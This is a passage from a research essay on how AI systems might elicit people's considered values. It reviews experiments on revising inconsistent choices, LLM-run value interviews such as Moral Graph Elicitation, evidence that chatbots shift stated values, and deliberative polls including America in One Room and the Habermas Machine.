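Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. Dominance therefore favours the first. However, if the last column comes up, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30.

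Herweg and colleagues tested whether 237 people at the University of Bonn followed four rules: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a form of consistency. This gave 948 combinations of a person and a rule. They call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. There was no violation in 59% of the combinations, and the behaviour was hard to interpret in 16%. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

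That result depends heavily on whom they count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revision only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had accepted the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. They also showed the gambles to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and chances, which hid how the outcomes of the two gambles lined up.

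| Rule | Intentional share, everyone | Only those who first accepted the rule | Plain lists, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% | 83% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% | 87% |

Herweg and colleagues argue that leaving these people out is a mistake, since someone who rejects a rule, breaks it and stands by both decisions is the clearest case of an intentional violation. That is true if the person understood the rule, but "rejecting" a rule here only means preferring to choose for oneself, which people may do because the rule confuses them or because they like choosing. Someone who declines every rule and then clicks through the revision screens without changing anything would count as breaking rules on purpose. In about 71% of the cases counted as intentional, the person had declined the rule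 from the beginning.

Making regret visible seems to matter less than one might expect. It may explain why 52% of people broke dominance in the original formats and nobody did with plain lists. But plain lists also make the better gamble much easier to spot, so the difference may have little to do with regret. For the other rules, most of the clear violations still counted as intentional.

The consistency figure also shows a weakness in the categories. With plain lists, people broke this rule by answering two identical questions differently, and 71% of the clear cases counted as intentional. Some of these people may have liked both gambles about equally and picked a different one each time, which is neither a mistake nor a considered objection to the rule. In the Cornell experiment, students who kept clashing choices said about a quarter of the time that they found some of the options equally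 good.

The experiments do not support a single estimate of how many violations are mistakes. The evidence that violations are mistakes is strongest for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, where people often revise their choices to fit a rule they have accepted and seldom to fit the opposite rule. For independence, some evidence suggests that people object to the rule, and some suggests that they do not understand it.

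### Correction, compliance and fatigue

People who make their conflicting choices consistent may be correcting a mistake, or may only be doing what the experimenters seem to want. The second explanation is less likely in experiments that never mention a rule. In one such experiment, described by Benjamin and colleagues, Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman let people revise some of their earlier choices. The average score rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent with expected utility theory. Some of the improvement in other experiments is therefore probably people correcting mistakes, although much inconsistency remained in this one.

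Small details can encourage compliance. The Cornell software told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers later recommended replacing "but" with "and". Matching options also had the same letters in different formats, which hinted that the answers should match. Only about 1% of students who revised conflicting choices said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice or admit doing this.

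Fatigue has the opposite effect and leads people to leave clashes alone. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of clashes unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule choose. They selected more rules, so they had more clashes to go through, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A researcher who treats every unrevised clash as a considered view will therefore overcount considered views, especially in longer sessions.

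Revision can also change what people want. When the Cornell students explained why they had revised conflicting choices, 46% of their answers were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second answer as a sign that the students came to understand their preferences better. It is equally consistent with the students having constructed their preferences as they answered, and they may not have known which was true.

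If revisions uncover something stable, people should give similar reconsidered answers on another day. The second Cornell session, held two to four weeks after the first, partly tests this. In the first session, the average number of transitivity violations per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1. It was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second session, then fell to 0.2. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, so they could not repeat their earlier answers. But they had not acquired much of a habit of choosing consistently.

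More encouragingly, reconsidered choices matched across the two sessions 72% of the time, versus 68% for untutored choices. Students who resolved conflicts arbitrarily would have had no reason to give the same answers twice, so this is some evidence that students were correcting mistakes. The gain is small, though, and more than a quarter of the reconsidered choices still differed between sessions.

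An AI could use the same procedure with the late-night viewer by showing them their midnight choices next to their morning answers and asking whether it makes sense for the two to differ. If the viewer says it does on Fridays, the AI could record that. If the viewer decides at breakfast that all the midnight choices were mistakes, the AI should ask again on another evening, because they usually think so at breakfast. It should also let them say they do not know. When the Cornell students declined to rank options after making circular choices among them, their most common explanation, given 46% of the time, was that they did not know which they preferred.

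## Can an interview by a language model bring out considered values?

When people revise conflicting choices, they give an AI their new decisions but not their reasons. If the late-night viewer decides that watching is fine on Fridays, an AI cannot tell without the reason whether a podcast would have done just as well. Some researchers therefore use a language model to interview people about what matters to them. An interview produces much more information than a record of choices, but the model may also suggest some of the answers.

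### Why ask for reasons?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because a preference only ranks one option above another. People form preferences by applying "thick" concepts such as beauty, humour or health, which both describe and evaluate. Calling a meal healthy, for example, describes what is in it and also recommends it. An AI that knew which concepts a person was applying could estimate what they would want in a new situation much better than one that had only a list of their past rankings.

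In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each concept separately, then weighs these evaluations against one another, and then acts. The weighing can fail, for example when someone has to choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, yet not find them equal either. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary in the second country would settle the choice, and it does not. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a score, and two scores are either equal or one is higher.

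Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on, instead of simply satisfying its user's preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which admits that it is unsure what the user wants and does not pretend that hard choices are easy. It also lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help the user harm others. It could help the would-be emigrant find out about jobs and visas, but would not choose the country.

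This proposal deals well with requests that no assistant should fulfil. But elicitation is still needed, because a good assistant sometimes puts the user's values ahead of their immediate request, and to do that it must know those values. A good assistant might play the late-night viewer another video or mention the time, and which is better depends on the viewer.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to companies, markets and governments. An AI can obey its operator perfectly and still harm users if the operator's goals conflict with theirs. For example, a platform reduces a user's wish for meaningful connection to an engagement metric, which investors then reduce to revenue. The paper calls for AI systems and institutions to share "thick models of value", which would preserve more of what the user wanted.

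Edelman and colleagues see problems with the two usual ways of representing values, as preferences and as written principles. Someone's preferences look the same whether they put career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Written principles leave too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could provide them, refuse, or only explain the concepts. Edelman and colleagues would therefore restrict what can count as a value. For instance, a value might have to be part of living well rather than a means to something else, or improve on a value the person held before.

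They are not quite right to say that such restrictions concern only the form of values and leave people free to decide what to care about. They give acquiring wealth as an example of something that is merely a means, but a trader who regards making money as a craft might sincerely disagree. They also describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Teaching a robot respect

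Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built an interview system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It asks one person about one value and turns the conversation into a reward model for that person. In their first study, the value was respect. A simulated robot moves around four orchards, one of which is its own, and earns rewards for picking apples but not for collecting rubbish. The user decides which behaviour is respectful, in five steps:

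1. The system sorts recordings of the robot into groups of similar behaviour and picks the most typical one from each group, so that a few examples cover a wide range.
2. The user says whether the robot is being respectful in each example and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which criteria the user is applying and suggests others.
4. The user responds to the guess and the suggestions. If their view has changed, they can go back and reassess the examples.
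5. The language model judges a second set of recordings and asks the user about the one it is least certain of.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example of the third step. The model guesses that the user cares about whether the robot stays in its own orchard, and suggests that the user also consider whether the robot picks up rubbish or steals apples.

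For the fifth step, the system calculates

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

A recording that the model rates as equally likely to be respectful or not has an uncertainty of 1, while one it rates as 90% likely to be respectful has an uncertainty of 0.2, so the system asks the user about the first. The full method repeats this until no recording has a high uncertainty, but in the studies each user had at most one round of revision and one of these questions. The language model then judges new recordings with the whole conversation as input.

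Blair and colleagues tested the system on 21 people at the University of Waterloo. In a second study, 9 people decided whom a driverless car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, each person labelled 50 scenarios, some of which tested the system's predictions. The researchers compared the system with a language model that received examples and explanations but made no guesses or suggestions, and with simple neural networks that learned only from labels.

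| Method | Examples per person | Respect (balanced accuracy) | Driverless car (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 4 or 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Network using the person's own labels | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| Network using everyone's labels | 30 | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50%. The reflective dialogue did better than the plain language model in both studies, but the second study had 9 people, so its gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. The reflective dialogue was still wrong about a third of the time. One version of the paper lists GPT-3.5 as the language model and the other lists GPT-4 Turbo. Both are now old, and a current model might do considerably better.

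In the second study, however, a simple network with 30 labels reached 79%. Blair and colleagues emphasise that their system needs fewer examples, but it may not save the user time. People took about 12 minutes to label 50 accidents, so 30 labels would take about seven minutes, while the dialogue took more than 18. They may have labelled quickly because they had just spent the dialogue thinking about accidents. The network also had the advantage of receiving each accident as a list of 26 numbers, and a network working from pictures reached only 67%. Even so, plain labelling may be the better use of a person's time when the relevant features are already known.

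The dialogue was more useful for respect, which people understood in very different ways. They used 12 criteria between them. One person cared only about whether the robot stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each. The network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing.

It is harder to tell whether the dialogue brought out considered values, because people labelled the test scenarios after it. Suppose the system suggests that picking up rubbish is respectful, and the user agrees and labels the scenarios accordingly. The system will then predict those labels well partly because it suggested the criterion. The plain language model has no record of the suggestion, so the comparison favours the dialogue. Five of the 21 people reconsidered their definitions of respect after seeing the suggestions. They may have recognised something they had overlooked,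 or gone along with the system. Collecting labels before the dialogue and again a few weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations.

Only 7 of 21 people in the first study and 1 of 9 in the second went back to reassess the examples. Since the dialogue improved accuracy in both studies, much of the benefit probably came from people explaining their criteria more fully rather than from reflecting more deeply and changing their minds. Those fuller explanations are still useful to an AI.

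### From a slogan to a values card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use interviews to find values that could guide a chatbot's answers to everyone, a method they call Moral Graph Elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. By this definition, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend expresses a value when they look for one that suits an intimate conversation, but not when they check that it is open.

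A word such as "honesty" is too vague for this purpose, so the method describes a value by what people pay attention to when they act on it. One honest person pays attention to how strong the evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether their words feel true to who they are. Each of these gets its own "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

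A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks the participant how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult message. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It then writes a card describing the participant's value and asks whether the card is accurate. The software also looks for an existing card that expresses the same value and, if it finds one, shows the participant that card instead.

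One participant, responding to a Christian girl who was considering an abortion, first wrote that it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about difficult choices in their own life, they recalled thinking they were pregnant in college and said they would have had an abortion. They said they had been scared and had not thought through the consequences. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

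The participant agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging someone in another religion would violate their own faith. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone and asked if they were satisfied with it. They said no. When it asked again, they answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them and ended the interview. Its earlier reassurance was misleading, since the cards were meant to guide a model's behaviour in general. The interview brought out an experience that a poll would have missed, but the card shown to the participant left out a condition they had insisted on.

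### Which value is wiser?

Participants then judge which values are wiser than others. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other or balance it with other concerns. GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the software draws an arrow to the wiser value.

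Part of the graph concerns a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework:

```
Context: motivation

Instilling discipline  ------>  Igniting curiosity

Fostering a healthy family environment
(no arrow to or from "Igniting curiosity")
```

Participants agreed that moving from discipline to curiosity made a person wiser. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity is a better way to reach it. Participants did not consider curiosity wiser or less wise than a healthy family environment, because someone who moved between those two would be deciding that something different mattered.

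To pick the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. For example, suppose participants also judged an invented value, "Working alongside the child", to be wiser than igniting curiosity. With PageRank's customary settings, the scores for these three values would be:

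| Value | Arrows leading to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0 | 18% |
| Igniting curiosity | 1 | 34% |
| Working alongside the child | 1 | 47% |

Counting arrows would leave the last two values tied. PageRank puts the invented value first because it also benefits from the support for curiosity. This ranking makes sense if we assume that people who accept both steps would also accept a direct move from the first value to the last. But different people may have judged the two steps, and nobody has compared the first value with the last. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

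### What approval shows

The trial's 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three messages: the one about abortion, the one about homework, or a question about which weapons the rioters of January 6th used. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. People whose first answers sounded like political slogans were as satisfied as the others. The method also scored higher than pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers tested pol.is with separate samples of 300 people. These results are good evidence that people find the cards recognisable and acceptable, which is hard to achieve on a subject like abortion.

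In a separate question, participants saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. An appendix to the paper describes these participants as having endorsed the wiser value over their own, which is a much stronger claim, because someone can accept that the ranking was fair and still think the other participants were wrong.

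Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would favour values from people with relevant experience. In the 60 conversations where participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top by PageRank but fell slightly by direct votes. The result is promising, but it covers only one value on one subject.

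Approving a card does not show that someone would stand by it after more thought, or that they would have rejected a different one. The software merged similar cards, so some participants ended up with a card from someone else's interview. After the trial, 95% of participants still said their card represented them well. The software may have matched them accurately, or people may readily accept any sympathetic description of themselves. The trial could have tested this by showing participants a plausible card that did not match their interview.

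People seem to approve AI-written accounts of their views easily. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. An AI then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly slightly. They changed fewer than 30% for every type of input, even when the AI had only the rating and had to supply all the reasons itself. Participants may have had some of those reasons themselves, but leaving a text unchanged is weak evidence that it contains their own reasons.

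Being able to edit may even give people false confidence. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had written with an AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work and left people less room to develop their own ideas. The writers did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control, because they could always change the final text. Participants who can edit a values card might feel the same.

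### Does the interviewer put values into people's mouths?

An interviewer decides what to ask about, which parts of an answer to repeat and which words to use. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation, it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they accepted. They make this criticism of systems that represent values as free text, but it also applies to values cards, since a language model writes them.

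Even a chatbot told not to steer people can change what they say they value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before giving advice on their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions not to advocate any values or recommend an action. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

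After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers compared the weight participants gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, with the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Participants who talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) relative to the readers. Most of this shift came from higher ratings for success and status, while concern for others fell little, if at all.

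By the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A values card written straight after the conversation might therefore have recorded a temporary emphasis as a lasting value. But the shift may have come from more thought about the personal side of the dilemma rather than from distortion, since the chatbots could raise considerations that the fixed text left out and the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading. The experiment does not show which of people's answers was more considered.

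In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot. Every chatbot gave the same accurate facts, but some framed them in pacifist terms and others in terms of saving public money, to influence people. After a single conversation, people's attitudes tended to shift in the chatbot's direction if the framing matched their values, and in the opposite direction if it did not. An interviewer could therefore influence people without telling them anything false. The effect might not show up in an average, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

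The influence can last longer when a chatbot is instructed to persuade. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute conversations with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether repeated conversations change people's values over years.

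None of them tested a values interview either. An interviewer that asks about someone's own past might influence them less than one that discusses a stranger's dilemma, because people can use their own memories to contradict it. The participant who objected to "Religious Adherence" certainly did not accept everything the chatbot wrote. The stories in Moral Graph Elicitation are more worrying, because the researchers had GPT-4 write them to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases. If a well-written story about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline won over as many people, the arrow would reflect the writing more than the values.

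### Checking the interviewer

Testing stories in both directions would be an easy safeguard. Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. In the interviews, the system could ask people to describe what matters to them before suggesting anything, as Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment partly does. It could also record which criteria came from the user and which from the model. It should write a person's conditions into the card and let people reject the card without having to argue.

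Using several language models might reduce the effect of one model's peculiarities, but it would not remove a bias they share. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people in similar directions. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reliably predict who shifted, so asking people whether they liked or trusted an interviewer is a poor test of its influence. Warnings may not help much. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect on their attitudes.

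Asking again later, without the AI, is a better test. A designer could also have the person compare the card with an account of their values from another source, without telling them which is which. *AI and My Values* (2026) did something similar with two charts of each person's values, one from a standard survey and one from a language model that had read their casual conversations with a chatbot. In the blind comparison, 75% thought the survey's chart represented them better and 25% preferred the model's.

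Casual conversations never touched on some of the values in the survey, but an interviewer could have asked about them, so interviews are not necessarily worse than surveys. The model also did better on some ambiguous survey questions, where knowing the person's circumstances helped. A designer might therefore use a survey to learn which values matter to someone and an interview to learn what those values mean in their life.

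An interview with the late-night viewer might produce a card about having an hour after work that nobody else has a claim on. To check it, the AI could suggest other ways to spend that hour, such as music or a walk, and ask a week later how they compared with the videos. If the viewer found them just as good, the card would have included something that was missing from the record of midnight choices. If the viewer missed the videos, the AI should ask what was special about them rather than try to persuade the viewer that the card was right.

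## Do views formed in deliberation last?

Asking people again weeks or months later is a good test of any view they formed with help from a chatbot or other people. Political scientists have run this test on deliberation, in which people discuss a question and weigh the arguments before they answer. Opinions can change a lot in a weekend, but much of the change then fades. How much fades seems to vary with the subject and with how long the researchers wait before asking again.

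### How a deliberative poll works

An ordinary poll asks people what they think now, even if they have hardly thought about the subject. A deliberative poll, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin invented, tries to measure what they would think under better conditions:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the public and survey it.
2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check it for balance.
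3. Participants discuss the proposals in randomly assigned small groups. The moderators have training in hiding their own opinions.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original survey again, in confidence.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussion, which shows how much opinions would have changed anyway. Participants never vote as a group or try to reach agreement. A deliberative poll makes people modestly better informed and then asks what they want, so it can observe some of what philosophers have to imagine when they define what people want as what they would want if they were better informed.

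### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Of the 526 registered voters who came, 523 stayed to the end, and a control group had another 844 people. Over a long weekend, groups of about 13 discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. On 26 proposals, Republicans and Democrats started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of a 0-to-10 scale.

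Some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
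| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group's opinions barely moved. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties ended up closer together or on the same side, and the difference from the control group was statistically significant. The gap widened slightly on a Green New Deal. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 or 14 points warmer on a "feeling thermometer", up from about 20.

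### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020. It averages each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they were before the weekend, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. The average could hide lasting changes on a few proposals.

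Other effects of the deliberation weekend seemed to last. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were more likely to follow the campaign and to think their political opinions were "worth listening to". Their votes matched their policy views more closely than the control group's did. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening, and think the weekend made people more engaged citizens even though their opinions reverted.

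The raw gap in voting probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers used what participants had said before the weekend to predict their votes. The predictions were about right for most people and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those slightly left of centre. The researchers estimated that the weekend's shift in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points overall, and by about six in that group.

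Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion does not undermine a deliberative poll as a public consultation, because the poll is meant to find out what people recommend while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual news and friends. That is a fair defence of a consultation that asks for advice once, but it is less useful to an AI that acts for one person over years. Suppose the late-night viewer spends a weekend discussing sleep with other shift workers and decides to stop watching at midnight, but by the following summer is watching until two. The viewer may have forgotten the arguments, given in to the feed, or tried early nights and found they made little difference. Only the last is a good reason to discard the weekend's conclusion.

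More of the shift in views lasted in a later poll on voting and elections. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform covers more than 500 people who deliberated by video and answered the survey again about three months later. The last column below gives the proportion of the original shift that remained.

| View | Before | After | Three months later | Shift remaining |
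|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% | 90% |

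These figures are encouraging, but the organisers' summary includes only policy proposals on which the change after three months differed significantly from the control group's, so it would omit any on which opinion reverted completely. Three months is also much shorter than ten months, and the 2019 participants returned home during a presidential campaign, so the two polls do not show whether views about elections last longer than views about immigration.

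### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls are expensive and need skilled moderators. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could do part of the work. Google DeepMind's system, the Habermas Machine, mediates between people who never meet or talk to one another. Unlike a deliberative poll, it is meant to produce a statement that the whole group can endorse.

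Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on people's rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula, predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and returns the winner. In the experiments, the system repeated this process to produce several winning statements, which participants then ranked themselves. They wrote criticisms of the top one, and the system used these to produce revised statements for a second vote.

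Participants in 75 groups preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the result does not show that the machine outperforms professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their criticisms than when it had not, which suggests that the criticisms themselves improved the statements.

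Participants' positions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise it by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to about one such change in every five groups. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, but it did rise in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation rather than the AI in particular.

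The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population, in three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. These participants heard from no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a mistake shared by the whole group could end up in its statement.

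Tessler and colleagues measured participants' positions immediately before and after each session, so these results don't show whether the new positions lasted. People may also endorse a group statement as a fair account of a disagreement without holding the view it expresses, just as they approve AI-written summaries of their own values fairly easily. In about two-thirds of rounds, participants said the group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did, but in 60% of rounds they said their view had not changed.

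### Since the Habermas Machine

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since even Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. This objection is stronger for elicitation than for politics, because a person's reflective preferences do not have to match anyone else's, while a committee has to agree on something.

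Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, propose extending the method to a thousand people by finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then within clusters of tables, and then across the clusters. They warn that large groups might produce bland statements, and that people could misstate their opinions to influence the result. They also leave open whether proposals that people reach without meeting will be accepted for long.

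Other researchers have used AI to prepare people for discussion rather than to mediate it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups had better discussions than the writers (by 0.27 standard deviations) and the video watchers (by 0.31). They justified their arguments more and showed more respect for opposing ones. The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, although a second model and human checks on 108 messages broadly matched its scores.

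People who talked to the chatbot tended to change their opinions during the reflection, while the others changed theirs during the discussion. An AI might therefore give one person some of the benefit of deliberation without a group. But the last survey came straight after the discussion, so the study can't show whether opinions formed this way last any longer.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because existing systems still require participants to read, write and come back. This would save participants a lot of time, but they would no longer think the issue through themselves, so the result would be a prediction of their considered view.

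*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation run by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project. Participants gave their opinions on five statements before and after discussion, although the workshop was not a deliberative poll. Thirty percent of participants changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. That shows some willingness to reconsider, but a comparison over one workshop cannot show whether they later changed back.

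### Are deliberated views better?

Discussion can make opinions worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a "law of group polarisation", by which groups that already lean one way tend to become more extreme. Members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they adjust their opinions to fit in. A group whose members all think the late-night viewer should give up videos might persuade one another that the viewer should give up the phone.

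Deliberative polls use balanced briefings and mixed groups to prevent the first effect, and confidential answers to prevent the second. The results of America in One Room suggest that these safeguards can work. Participants' opinions mostly became less extreme, and the control group rules out a nationwide shift toward moderation that month. But the experiment tested all the safeguards together, so it does not show which ones mattered.

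Confidential surveys also do not remove all social pressure, because people spend a weekend with their group and may come to want its approval. The Habermas Machine keeps participants apart, but their positions still moved towards the majority view more often than towards the minority view. Its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight (36%) than their share of the group (29%), and Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved because they had seen more statements favouring the majority. Some may still have moved because they could tell from the statements that they were outnumbered.

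The people who write the briefing also have influence. Participants in America in One Room moved left on immigration and right on the economy, so the materials did not push everything in one direction, but they could still have favoured the left on immigration and the right on the economy. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but people can miss a slant in the choice of facts or experts. A stricter test would be to give randomly chosen groups different briefings, each approved by a balanced committee, and check whether the groups reached similar conclusions.

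Some people also have more say than others. America in One Room included only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants discussed whether they should have to leave, although some participants had undocumented relatives or friends. Within a group, confident speakers can dominate. The Habermas Machine gives each person's predicted ranking equal weight, but Tessler and colleagues point out that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

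The evidence on deliberative polls comes largely from people who run them. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes the method as "more or less owned and operated" by Fishkin. The results are still worth taking seriously because the research includes control groups and public data, but independent replications would make them more convincing.

The reason people changed their view is the best evidence that the new one is better. Democrats became less keen on some expensive proposals after discussing the national debt. They also became less keen on a $15 minimum wage after hearing how much conditions vary between regions, although most still supported it. Both considerations are relevant, and people who had overlooked them were probably right to think again. A Republican who changed sides after hearing about somebody's undocumented cousin is a harder case. The Republican may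 have learned something about the policy's effects, or may have ignored everything else because of one sympathetic example.

### What persistence proves

A view that lasts for months was probably more than a passing mood or a wish to please the group, but its persistence does not show that it is correct or well reasoned. Someone who hears a false statistic and never sees a correction may believe it for life. A view can also last because everyone around the person shares it.

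In experiments cited by Li and colleagues, conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Teng and colleagues' persuasive chatbot also made lasting changes to people's moral judgements, but only the first result gives us much reason to think that people ended up closer to the truth.

When a change of opinion fades, the result is equally ambiguous, because people can forget a good argument as easily as a bad one. Researchers could learn more by showing participants the original arguments again after ten months, along with any new ones, before repeating the survey. If participants returned to the opinions they held at the end of the weekend, they had probably forgotten their reasons. If they didn't, they may have found better reasons since, or the original change may have depended on the setting and the other people there.

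## How can a system tell a change of values from noise?

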